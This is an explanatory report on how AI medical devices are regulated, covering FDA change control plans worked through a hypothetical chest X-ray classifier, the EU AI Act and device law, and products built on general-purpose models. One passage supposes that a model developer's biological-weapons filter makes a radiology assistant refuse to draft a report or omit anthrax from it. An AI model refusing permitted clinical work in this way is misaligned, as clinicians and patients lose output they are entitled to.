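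### Adding a scanner to System A

Suppose the FDA has cleared System A to find pneumonia on images from two makes of X-ray machine, and several hospitals buy a third make. Its images are the same kind but have different contrast, which could cause the classifier to make errors. The developer foresaw this, and its plan covers any digital chest X-ray machine above a stated resolution.

The plan requires sensitivity and specificity to each be at least 85% on the new machine's images. To allow for chance, the lower end of each measure's 95% confidence interval must also reach 85%. On the two older machines, the retrained version must perform about as well as the original, within a margin set in the plan. These thresholds are illustrative, because the FDA does not prescribe one figure for all devices.

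The developer retrains the classifier on images from three hospitals that use the new machine, then tests it on 800 images from three other hospitals, 400 with pneumonia and 400 without. The test set is locked, meaning the model's developers cannot see it or train on it. The FDA recommends using different sites for training and testing because a model may learn features specific to one hospital.

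The first retrained version finds 352 of the 400 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 88%. The confidence interval runs from about 84.4% to 90.8%, so this version fails. The developer must record the failure and cannot release the version. Hospitals keep using the existing version with the older machines.

If the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted image files, the developer could fix the fault and repeat the test. It could not lower the pass mark to 84% and release the update. Departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could ask a court to stop sales or seize the product.

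A later version, trained on more images, finds 364 of the 400 cases, a sensitivity of 91%, with an interval from about 87.8% to 93.4%. If it also passes the specificity test and the tests on the older machines, the developer can document the change, update the labelling and release it without a new 510(k).

Testing several versions raises the chance that one passes by luck. A version whose true sensitivity was exactly 85% would have roughly a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test. If the developer tried ten such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passed would be about 22%. If the developer reused the same images instead, it might gradually learn which cases the test contains. The FDA therefore asks developers how they will prevent bias if they use a test set more than once.

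### Changes outside the plan

The FDA gives an example close to System A. A company sells software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan covers improving sensitivity and supporting additional X-ray machines. The company then retrains the model on the same images to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the company still needs a new application because its plan did not cover that function.

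The same accuracy on the same images may be enough for one medical use but too low for another, because missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a misplaced tube. The FDA also thinks most new medical uses would be difficult to judge in advance.

The plan for System A would therefore have the following effects.

| Change to System A | New application? |
|---|---|
| Accept images from a new X-ray machine that meets the plan's specifications | no, if it passes the tests |
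| Detect tuberculosis as well as pneumonia | yes |
| Give results directly to patients instead of radiologists | yes |
| Add the new machine, but test against one radiologist's opinion when the plan required three | yes |

In the last row, the developer planned the change but did not follow the protocol. The FDA gives a similar example in which a company retrains ventilator software but cannot use the reference standard in its plan, which is how experts decide the right answer. Changing that standard can change the software's apparent accuracy even if the software is no better.

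System B, the genome model, needs no plan as long as scientists use it only for research, so its developer can retrain it as often as it likes.

### What users learn

The FDA recommends that makers tell users in the labelling that a device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so users know an update may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should explain what changed, how well the new version performs and what data support it. The labelling should not describe changes that the available version does not yet contain.

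Radiologists using System A would need to know which X-ray machines the new version supports and how well it performed on each. The FDA also asks makers to consider whether users can decline an update. Another question is whether the maker will run old images through the new version and tell patients if the result changes in a way that matters to their care.

The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but makers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the FDA can see.

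### How many devices have plans

Few companies have used the option so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers considered the process accessible to companies with different levels of experience and could not identify what kept others from using it, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

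Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identifies 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024, fewer than the 15 in the first paper.

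Poor records may explain part of the difference. In the radiology review, the FDA's database conflicted with its public summaries for nine of the 34 devices. Even by the highest count, about five in six AI devices authorised in 2024 had no plan.

Most planned changes in radiology involve retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm, so the scanner update for System A is a typical use of a plan.

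### One update in practice

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, shows how a plan works in practice. The software analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as inputs alongside the scan. If lung capacity is missing, the software uses the original model, which needs only the scan.

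The plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The company also had to show that neither figure had fallen by more than ten percentage points. It tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data.

| Result on 300 patients | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
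| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The update passed, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. On the thin-slice scans that the company designed Fibresolve for, the new version identified only one more of the 40 patients with the disease. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung function was still good.

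This is reasonable evidence that the update did no serious harm, but weaker evidence about today's patients, because the scans date from 2005 to 2018 and the company already knew how the original version had performed on them. The ten-point margin was also generous. With a much larger test set, an update could pass even if its sensitivity were nine points below the original's. The authors include people at IMVARIA, so an independent test on recent scans would be useful.

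### Plans cannot foresee everything

A maker has to describe a change before it knows exactly what the device will need. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on European device law, argues that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot describe future changes when they apply. For example, System A's developer might discover two years after clearance that a new type of network works much better. If the protocol allowed only retraining of the old network, the plan would not cover the new one.

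The developer can ask the FDA to authorise a revised plan. The agency intends to focus its review on the changes, and a shorter type of 510(k) may be enough. This still takes time, but the FDA needs a description of a change before it can approve a test for it. Supporters also compare plans with the older system, in which every significant update needed its own review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, such reviews could delay improvements for patients.

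Advance approval works least well for the most ambitious AI products. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) discusses medical agents that would keep changing after release, and treats the PCCP as the main way to reconcile them with a system that approves fixed products. A plan could allow such an agent to adjust within narrow limits, but could not sensibly authorise it to take on whatever new medical tasks it learned to do.

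Developers may also use another AI model to choose between possible updates. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance sets no standard for deciding whether such an AI judge is reliable. The article proposes that makers also document an independent clinical evaluation of each update chosen this way. That seems sensible, because a judge that shared the model's mistakes could approve a worse version. The FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, so its approach may change.

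### Gradual drift

A device can get worse without any update. If a hospital changes its scanners or starts treating different patients, the images may no longer resemble those used to test System A. A plan permits the developer to retrain the software but does not necessarily require it to. The FDA does not count skipping a planned change as a departure from the plan.

Small declines are hard to detect. Suppose System A's sensitivity falls from 90% to 87% at a hospital that X-rays 50 patients a day, 5% of whom have pneumonia. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline with a standard statistical test, the hospital would need about 840 confirmed pneumonia cases, which would take about 11 months to collect.

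The developer could detect the decline sooner by combining results from many hospitals. The FDA expects makers to monitor devices as they make changes under a plan, and *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring for this kind of drift. But the review of radiology devices found that the public summaries described neither continuous performance monitoring nor preset triggers for retraining. The confidential plans may include these measures, but hospitals cannot tell whether they do.

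Standards can slip from one predicate to the next, and updates can add to the decline if each version is slightly worse than the last. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the one before it and the original, which should stop small losses from adding up. This protection depends on the margin the plan allows and on test images that still represent current patients.

*Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that regulators have not specified how makers should measure a device's safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes requiring makers to keep showing that certain measures stay within set limits, such as how closely the predicted probability of a disease matches how often patients have it. Devices with stable results could then have fewer reviews. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, would limit special monitoring to AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and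 could seriously harm patients, and rely on the ordinary device safety rules for the rest.

These proposals are compatible. A developer of software that only sharpens images could rely on ordinary complaint reports, while System A's developer could regularly check a sample of X-rays against confirmed diagnoses. To protect patients between updates, the plan could require an investigation if sensitivity fell below 85%, the same minimum that updates must meet.

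### Missing public detail

Public summaries also contain too little detail about the plans. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of plans had all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. The radiology review scored documentation on an eight-point scale. The average score was five, and some devices scored zero.

Companies have a fair reason to keep some details private, because a full protocol could reveal how they select data or design their models. The FDA can examine the protocol without publishing it. To judge an update, a hospital needs to know the pass mark, the kinds of patients in the test and the result, but not the model's design. Publishing those three facts would disclose few trade secrets. The statute already allows the FDA to require labelling for safe use as a device changes, so the agency could ask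 for more disclosure without waiting for Congress.

### Britain, Canada and international principles

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on five guiding principles for these plans. A plan should stay within specific limits, match its controls to the risk, be based on evidence, be transparent and cover the product's whole life. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the principles call for clearly defined changes that makers can verify.

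The principles give the three regulators a common approach but not a common authorisation. If the FDA authorises System A's plan, the developer must still follow British and Canadian rules when it updates the product in those countries. Health Canada's guidance on machine-learning devices lets a maker include a plan in its licence application. The MHRA's support for the principles does not by itself exempt a British update from review, whereas the American statute contains a specific exemption.

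More countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can introduce these plans. The European Union's AI Act also has a provision on planned changes. British and American officials are working on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Closer agreement among regulators would help small companies most, because they could use the same tests in several countries.

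### Lessons for frontier rules

Legislators could approve a formula in advance for updating compute thresholds, much as the FDA approves a protocol before it knows what the retrained model will look like. California instead requires a new law for each change, while the EU leaves changes to officials' discretion.

Suppose California wanted to cover the 20 models trained with the most compute. The law could require the department to reset the threshold each January to the training compute of the twentieth model. It could also set a minimum of 10^26 operations and limit increases to fourfold a year, which is about how fast frontier training runs have been growing. System B's developer would then know that the threshold could not fall to 2.25 × 10^24. This would keep the law focused on the frontier, but it would not address small models with dangerous abilities, and the department would need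 reliable figures from developers.

A frontier developer could also agree on a plan with a regulator for the model itself, listing routine updates, the tests for each one and the results that would prevent release. Large developers already write safety frameworks under SB 53, but no regulator approves them. A device maker needs a new authorisation to change the pass marks in its FDA plan, so the plan is a stronger commitment than those frameworks.

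The comparison fails when an update changes what a model can be used for. System A has the same task before and after retraining, so its developer can keep using the same test. A single training run may make a general-purpose model better at programming, chemistry and persuasion, including in ways its developer did not expect. Almost no major update would fit the plan if every new ability needed a new application, as the detection of a collapsed lung does, but if the plan allowed any new ability, the regulator would have approved very little in advance.

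Frontier risks are also harder to measure. Doctors can establish whether a patient had pneumonia and compare the answer with System A's, but there is no comparable reference answer for whether a model would help somebody cause a catastrophe. Even with a perfect test, ruling out rare failures would require very large samples. If a model behaved safely in 400 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials with no failures, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

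A device maker can usually correct a bad update, and the FDA asks whether the maker's plan includes a way to restore an earlier version. System A's developer could send the old classifier back to every hospital. A frontier developer could likewise restore an earlier version of a model it ran on its own servers, but it could not do so for copies that other people had already downloaded.

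## AI medical devices under two European laws

The FDA reviews AI devices under one body of product law, but a company that sells the same device in the European Union will soon have to satisfy two. It already has to comply with either the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which covers products such as scanners and diagnostic software, or the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. From 2 August 2028, most AI devices will also have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules depend on what a product is for, not training compute, so they apply to System A, the chest X-ray classifier, even though it is far below every compute threshold.

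### How a device becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act covers AI that is a product regulated by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Section A of the annex lists the MDR and the IVDR, along with laws on goods such as toys and lifts.

For medical devices, the outside body is a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the vast majority of AI devices need this check, which automatically makes them high-risk. The main exceptions are devices that makers may certify themselves, such as some in class I, the MDR's lowest risk class.

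Legislators therefore relied on device law to determine how dangerous a medical AI system is, rather than writing a separate test. As a result, a change to the device classes also changes the reach of the AI Act. If legislators moved a type of diagnostic software into class I, its maker would usually be exempt from both notified-body assessment and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

System B, the genome model, is outside these rules as long as scientists use it only for research. If a company sold it to hospitals for interpreting patients' BRCA1 variants, it would be a genetic test under the IVDR. A notified body would then have to assess it, so it too would be high-risk under the AI Act.

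### Duties that overlap and duties that are new

Much of what the AI Act requires is familiar to device makers, who already manage risks, keep technical files and monitor their products after sale. The table compares the two laws.

| Subject | What device law already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | assess and reduce risks to patients and users | consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
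| Data | clinical evidence for the intended patients | examine training and test data for gaps and bias |
| Documentation | a technical file | details of how the developer designed and trained the AI |
| Records | complaints and incidents | automatic logs of the system's operation |
| Human oversight | safe design and clear instructions | features that let a person understand, override or stop the system |
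| Accuracy and security | evidence of performance and IT security | protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data |
| Monitoring after sale | a monitoring plan and regular reports | checks that the system still meets the AI Act |
| Hospitals | few duties | follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and monitor how it works |

The duties on data, logs and hospitals are the most clearly new. The others mostly extend work the maker already does, and Taylor Wessing advises companies to add them to their existing quality system and technical files instead of creating a second set.

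The AI Act also avoids some duplication. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, so the developer does not need a second certificate from another organisation. If System A missed a case of pneumonia and the patient died, the developer would report the death under device law, and would have to report it separately under the AI Act only if the incident involved a breach of fundamental rights.

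### What Section B would change

The second list in Annex I, Section B, includes the laws on aircraft and cars. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to those products. Article 2(2) limits it to the rule that classifies them as high-risk, a new provision on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector.

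A device in Section B would therefore still be classified as high-risk, but the AI Act would not require its maker to check the training data for bias or build in logging. The hospital would also lose its duties under the Act. Patients would get equivalent protection only if legislators or the Commission added it to device law.

This is why the main dispute about medical AI in Europe became whether medical devices belong in Section A or Section B of an annex to the AI Act. Each duty in the Act applies to products under Section A unless it is removed, but applies to products under Section B only if it is added.

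### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

The Commission made two proposals within a month that treated AI medical devices differently. In November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. According to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, the amendments would keep the AI requirements directly applicable to devices but delay them until standards and guidance were ready.

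On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate revision of the MDR and the IVDR, mainly to address weaknesses in device law. An evaluation had found that these weaknesses reduced the supply of devices, held back innovation and harmed patient safety (European Commission, 2025). A small part of the proposal would amend Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) to move medical devices to Section B.

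Parliament then went further than the Commission had in the Omnibus. On 26 March 2026, it voted to delete Section A and move its laws to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary from IPN, a Portuguese innovation centre. The move would have covered toys and lifts as well as medical devices.

The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements for devices. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that largely followed the Council's position. They moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

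The treatment of machinery shows how a product can leave Section A without losing its safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which put the deal into law, requires the Commission to copy the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules. The copied requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the high-risk rules for devices. They cover data, oversight, quality management, monitoring and incident reports, but not the AI Act's duties for organisations that use the machines.

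### What the new regulation gives device makers

Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Its most immediate benefit for device makers is a one-year delay of the high-risk rules for their products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reason given in the preamble is that standards and national authorities' preparations were late.

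It also adds Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (detailed rules that supplement a law) by 2 August 2027 to remove duplicate duties. These acts can limit the AI Act's duties for a product if the law on that product protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, but they must not lower the overall level of protection.

The MDR already requires System A's developer to assess the harm from a missed pneumonia, so a delegated act could excuse the developer from repeating that analysis for risk management under the AI Act. It probably could not excuse the developer from considering discrimination, unless device law already required an equivalent check. The Commission can limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, so it cannot use this power to remove the duties of hospitals, which are in Article 26.

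The preamble is a little inconsistent about how much duplication exists. One recital says the high-risk requirements complement product laws "without duplicating them", while another gives the need to minimise duplication as the reason for the new power. The Commission will have to decide for each duty whether it duplicates product law.

A narrower definition of "safety component" helps makers of larger machines. AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience no longer counts, provided its failure would not endanger anyone. Suppose a CT scanner has one AI feature that predicts when it will need maintenance and another that sets the radiation dose. The maintenance feature should now fall outside the high-risk rules if a wrong prediction causes only a delay, but the dose feature should not. A feature that sharpens images is harder to classify because it improves performance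 but could also blur out a small tumour.

The new definition does not change System A's high-risk status. The classifier is itself a medical device, so it is high-risk whether or not it is a safety component of something else.

Several smaller changes are useful to a company like System A's developer:

- Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.
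- Developers can test high-risk devices in real-world conditions before sale under a plan, although device law on clinical studies still applies.
- Notified bodies approved under device law can check the AI requirements for the time being if they have shown certain competences, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- The Commission must ask for technical standards that companies can use to comply with both laws, and must publish guidelines on combining them by 1 August 2027.

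The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo had earlier criticised the AI Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems, and thinks the amendments left that problem in place.

For System A, this criticism is mostly fair. The extra year is certain, but the relief from duplicate duties depends on delegated acts and standards that the Commission and others still have to write. If these are late again, the developer will face either the full set of duties in August 2028 or another postponement. The power in Article 2(13) still matters, because it comes with a deadline and could remove much of the repeated work.

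### Where the device reform stands

The argument continued after the May deal because Parliament and the Council were still considering the Commission's proposal to revise the MDR and the IVDR. In April, the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, had welcomed the proposal's general aim of simplification by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

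Most companies care about the proposal for reasons other than AI. In *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, Trevino lists looser classification for some devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, special routes for breakthrough products and more predictable timetables at notified bodies. The looser classification could also matter for AI, since a device that no longer needs a notified body normally stops being high-risk under the AI Act.

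In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), TÜV-Verband warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act with little public attention. TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, some of which work as notified bodies. Its members earn money from independent checks, so its warnings call for some caution, but they also see the products' technical files.

Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband objected to exemptions from the AI Act the same day, which suggests that the text still includes the move to Section B or something close to it.

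Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* reports that national health ministers agreed on their own position soon afterwards. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* dates the Council's decision to 8 December and criticises lower safety requirements for AI. If the Council now accepts a smaller role for the AI Act, it has moved away from the position it defended in May.

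Neither vote changes the law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text. Until they do, devices remain in Section A. System A's developer has less than 20 months to prepare for duties that the reform could remove before they apply. In May, Taylor Wessing advised companies not to pause their preparations because of the postponement. That is prudent, but a small company might reasonably start with work that is useful under either outcome, such as checking its data for bias, and leave AI Act paperwork until later.

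### The case for a single device law

Industry's main argument is that the danger from a medical AI system cannot be separated from the danger of the device. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The MDR already requires the software's maker to show that the results are clinically valid and to manage safety throughout the product's life. The association argues that a separate process for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check. It makes the same argument about glucose monitors that use AI, and says that Section B would apply the safeguards more coherently without reducing them.

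The strongest part of this case is that the people who assess medical devices are better placed than a general AI regulator to answer medical questions, such as whether 90% sensitivity is good enough for a cancer test. A single law would also give companies one definition of a significant change and one set of standards.

The claim about a separate process is weaker, because the AI Act places the AI requirements inside the ordinary device assessment. The extra cost comes from paying staff to prepare the additional content of the file and paying the notified body for the hours it spends reading it. To illustrate how the policies differ with an invented example, suppose the AI Act adds six months of work for one specialist at €8,000 a month, and four of those months repeat what the MDR already requires.

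| Policy | Extra cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Section A, with no delegated acts | €48,000 |
| Section A, with all duplicate duties removed | €16,000 |
| Section B, before device law adds AI requirements | none |
| Section B, after device law adds equivalent requirements | about €16,000 |

On these figures, removing duplication saves as much as moving to Section B and then restoring the lost safeguards. Any lasting advantage of Section B would therefore have to come from clearer law, unless its supporters also want to drop the new duties. Cost matters most to small companies. A cost of €48,000 comes to €4,800 per hospital for a developer with ten customers, but €120 for one with 400.

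### The case for keeping devices under the AI Act

Two days before the March vote, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) urged Parliament to reject the move. In it, legal researchers Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu argue that device law assesses safety and performance but does not fully address biased data, lack of transparency and unequal results across patient groups. They also value the AI Act's wider focus on fundamental rights.

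Their second concern is timing. Parliament planned to reproduce the AI requirements in device law later, through delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of when these would be adopted or what they would cover. In the meantime, hospitals would be using the systems on patients.

Many errors arise when a doctor relies too much on a program or uses it on patients it was not designed for. The AI Act requires hospitals to monitor AI systems and train staff, while medical device law concentrates on manufacturers. Health Action International cites a warning from European doctors that removing the hospital requirements would leave health professionals without the support they need to use AI safely.

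Finally, the paper argues that Section B would not simplify anything. Each sector would have to write its own version of the AI requirements, at its own speed, so a patient, a factory worker and a passenger could end up with different levels of protection from similar technology. The paper adds that this uncertainty could slow adoption of medical AI, because hospitals want to trust a product before they buy it.

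The argument about timing is now somewhat weaker, because the AI Act's high-risk duties would not protect any patient before August 2028 under either section. Device law also takes some account of unequal performance, since a maker needs clinical evidence for the patients it intends to serve. The argument about hospitals is much harder to answer, because it concerns a real gap in device law that even the arrangement for machinery would not close.

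The EU could reach a reasonable compromise by following the example of machinery. It could move devices to Section B on condition that device law first includes the missing AI requirements, with a fixed date and no gap in protection. For hospitals, it could either keep Article 26 of the AI Act in force or write similar duties into the device regulations. Industry would get its single law, and patients would keep all the protections they are due under the AI Act. Moving devices without those conditions would reduce protection.

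### System A under both laws

Suppose System A's developer plans to launch in Europe in September 2028. Under the MDR, software that gives information for diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher. System A may be in class IIb if an error, such as missing a case of pneumonia, could seriously harm a patient's health. In either class, the developer must have a notified body assess it, so System A is high-risk under the AI Act.

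The developer prepares one technical file for both laws. The MDR requires the developer to show that the classifier detects pneumonia accurately enough in its intended patients. The AI Act also requires the developer to examine its 200,000 training images and its test images for bias that could affect health or lead to discrimination.

Suppose the test set contains 400 patients with pneumonia, including 40 from an ethnic minority. The classifier performs as follows.

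| Patients with pneumonia | Correctly identified | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 331 of 360 | 91.9% |
| Minority group | 28 of 40 | 70.0% |
| All patients | 359 of 400 | 89.8% |

The overall figure looks good despite a serious gap between the groups. The minority group's result rests on only 40 patients, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, but even 82% is well below the majority's result. A careful notified body might find this gap under the MDR alone, but the AI Act requires the developer to look for it.

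To run this check, the developer needs to know patients' ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Regulation 2026/1744 allows companies to use such data, under strict security, to find and correct bias when no other data would work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A developer that retrains System A a year later may therefore have to collect the data again to see whether the bias has returned.

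The other added requirements are modest for a classifier of this kind. The software must keep logs, and radiologists must be able to understand its limits and overrule it. Each hospital must assign a competent person to oversee it and must monitor it for problems. The developer must also find a notified body that can assess the AI requirements, which may be the hardest step if few bodies have qualified by then.

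Compared with FDA review, the European process asks more about fairness and about what happens in the hospital.

### Updates and planned changes

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the product's intended purpose.

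Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the American change plan, but the AI Act contains much less detail about the tests an update must pass.

System A's developer retrains it and sends out a new version, rather than having it learn in the hospital, so someone could argue that the specific rule does not apply. This should rarely matter, because the general definition excludes changes that the developer planned for in the first assessment.

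A change that needs no new assessment under the AI Act may still need one under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The MDR generally requires a developer to tell its notified body about substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether to assess them.

| Change to System A | AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Support a new X-ray machine, as described in the original file | no new assessment | notified body may need to assess it |
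| Support a new X-ray machine that the file did not mention | new assessment if the change affects compliance | notified body may need to assess it |
| Detect tuberculosis, which the file did not mention | new assessment | new assessment |

The AI Act can be more flexible than the device regulations on planned updates. But device makers will benefit little unless the revised device regulations accept the same update plans and define a substantial change in the same way.

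The AI Act's transitional rule creates another difficulty because it exempts devices already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. According to Regulation 2026/1744, one lawful sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later copies of the same model.

If System A's developer brought the launch forward to July 2028, it could keep selling the same version for years without complying with the high-risk rules. A rival that launched an identical classifier in September would have to comply from its first sale. System A would lose this advantage if its design changed significantly, so its developer would have a reason to avoid improving it. The rule on planned changes would be of little help, because those changes must be set out in a product's first assessment under the AI Act, and System A would not have had one.

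It is unclear whether retraining on new images counts as a significant change of design. If it does, a developer might leave a known weakness unfixed to avoid the extra work. If it does not, an old classifier could remain exempt from the bias checks indefinitely, even after several new versions. The Commission could reduce both problems by letting developers improve safety without losing the exemption, but ending it for every device after a few years.

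## Medical products built on general-purpose models

The developer of System A, the chest X-ray classifier, trained its own software and decides when to change it. The radiology firm behind System C, an assistant built on another company's general-purpose model, controls only part of its product. Frontier law applies to the model's developer and device law applies to the radiology firm, but the assistant's safety depends on both companies.

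### Responsibility along the supply chain

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a general-purpose model through the developer's online service and sells hospitals an assistant that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports. Because the assistant analyses medical images, it is a medical device. Different laws apply to the developer, the firm and the hospitals.

| Party | Main laws | What they cover | What they leave open |
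|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | frontier laws such as SB 53, the EU's rules for general-purpose models, export controls | catastrophic or systemic risk, national security | accuracy on X-rays, how long the model stays available |
| Radiology firm | medical device law | safety and performance of the finished assistant | the model's dangerous abilities |
| Hospital | privacy, licensing and malpractice law; in the EU, also the AI Act from August 2028 | how staff use the assistant | changes made by the suppliers |

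In August 2026, the FDA discussed products like this in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that does not change policy. According to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the device maker would remain responsible for showing that the finished product is safe and effective, even if the maker knows little about how another company trained or updated the model. The radiology firm would therefore be responsible for changes that it does not control and may not notice.

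Frontier AI laws give limited help to a firm that builds a medical product on another developer's model. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report when it substantially modifies a frontier model, but the developer does not have to report whether the model still recognises small tumours. The AI Act entitles the firm to information about the model, but does not require the developer to keep supplying the model.

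The hospital knows even less, since it usually contracts with the radiology firm, not the model's developer. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* advises healthcare providers to review their supplier contracts and malpractice cover, and to define when a doctor must step in.

### When the developer changes the model

Hall Render notes that a foundation model can affect which requests a medical product refuses and how it formats its answers. A safety measure aimed at a risk that frontier law addresses could therefore make a medical device worse. Suppose the model's developer adds a filter against biological weapons that blocks detailed discussion of anthrax. A widened space between the lungs on a chest X-ray can be a sign of inhaled anthrax. After the update, System C might omit that possibility from a draft report or refuse to write the report.

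The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls device makers could use to deal with such updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One answer is version pinning, in which the model developer promises to keep a named version unchanged for a set period. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, recommends pinning and advance notice of updates in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It has also proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes.

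Nightly tests would find a general decline quickly but could miss a rare failure. If an update spoils one report in 1,000, a random test set of 500 cases has about a 61% chance of containing no affected case, and rerunning the same cases the next night would not help. The firm would need to add unusual but important cases, such as suspected anthrax.

A predetermined change control plan could let the firm replace the model without a new application. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how NHS England tested this idea on a tool that summarises patient records. The team considered whether a plan could cover an upgrade from version 3.7 to 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude. It worked with synthetic data in a test environment.

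MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a plan that set out the evidence and human approval needed for each type of change. The team could make a change only if the new version passed checks on qualities such as completeness and the rate of hallucinations (statements the model invents). Switching to a new model could count as a minor or major change, depending partly on whether it came from the same family as the old one. The MHRA also found that using another language model as a judge did not provide enough assurance on its own.

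Draft British regulations would give such plans a legal basis, but only for devices overseen by an Approved Body, Britain's counterpart to a notified body. That excludes class I devices, which their makers certify themselves. EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool* reports that one class I tool, which drafts discharge letters, is already in use at two London hospital trusts. The rules on replacing models are loosest for class I devices, because the maker can judge for itself whether a new language model is safe enough, even though nobody outside the company has checked the original.

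The FDA is also considering voluntary master files for foundation models. A developer would give the agency confidential details of its model, such as training data and known failures, and device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a capsule manufacturer that discloses its ingredients to the FDA but not to the drug company that buys the capsules.

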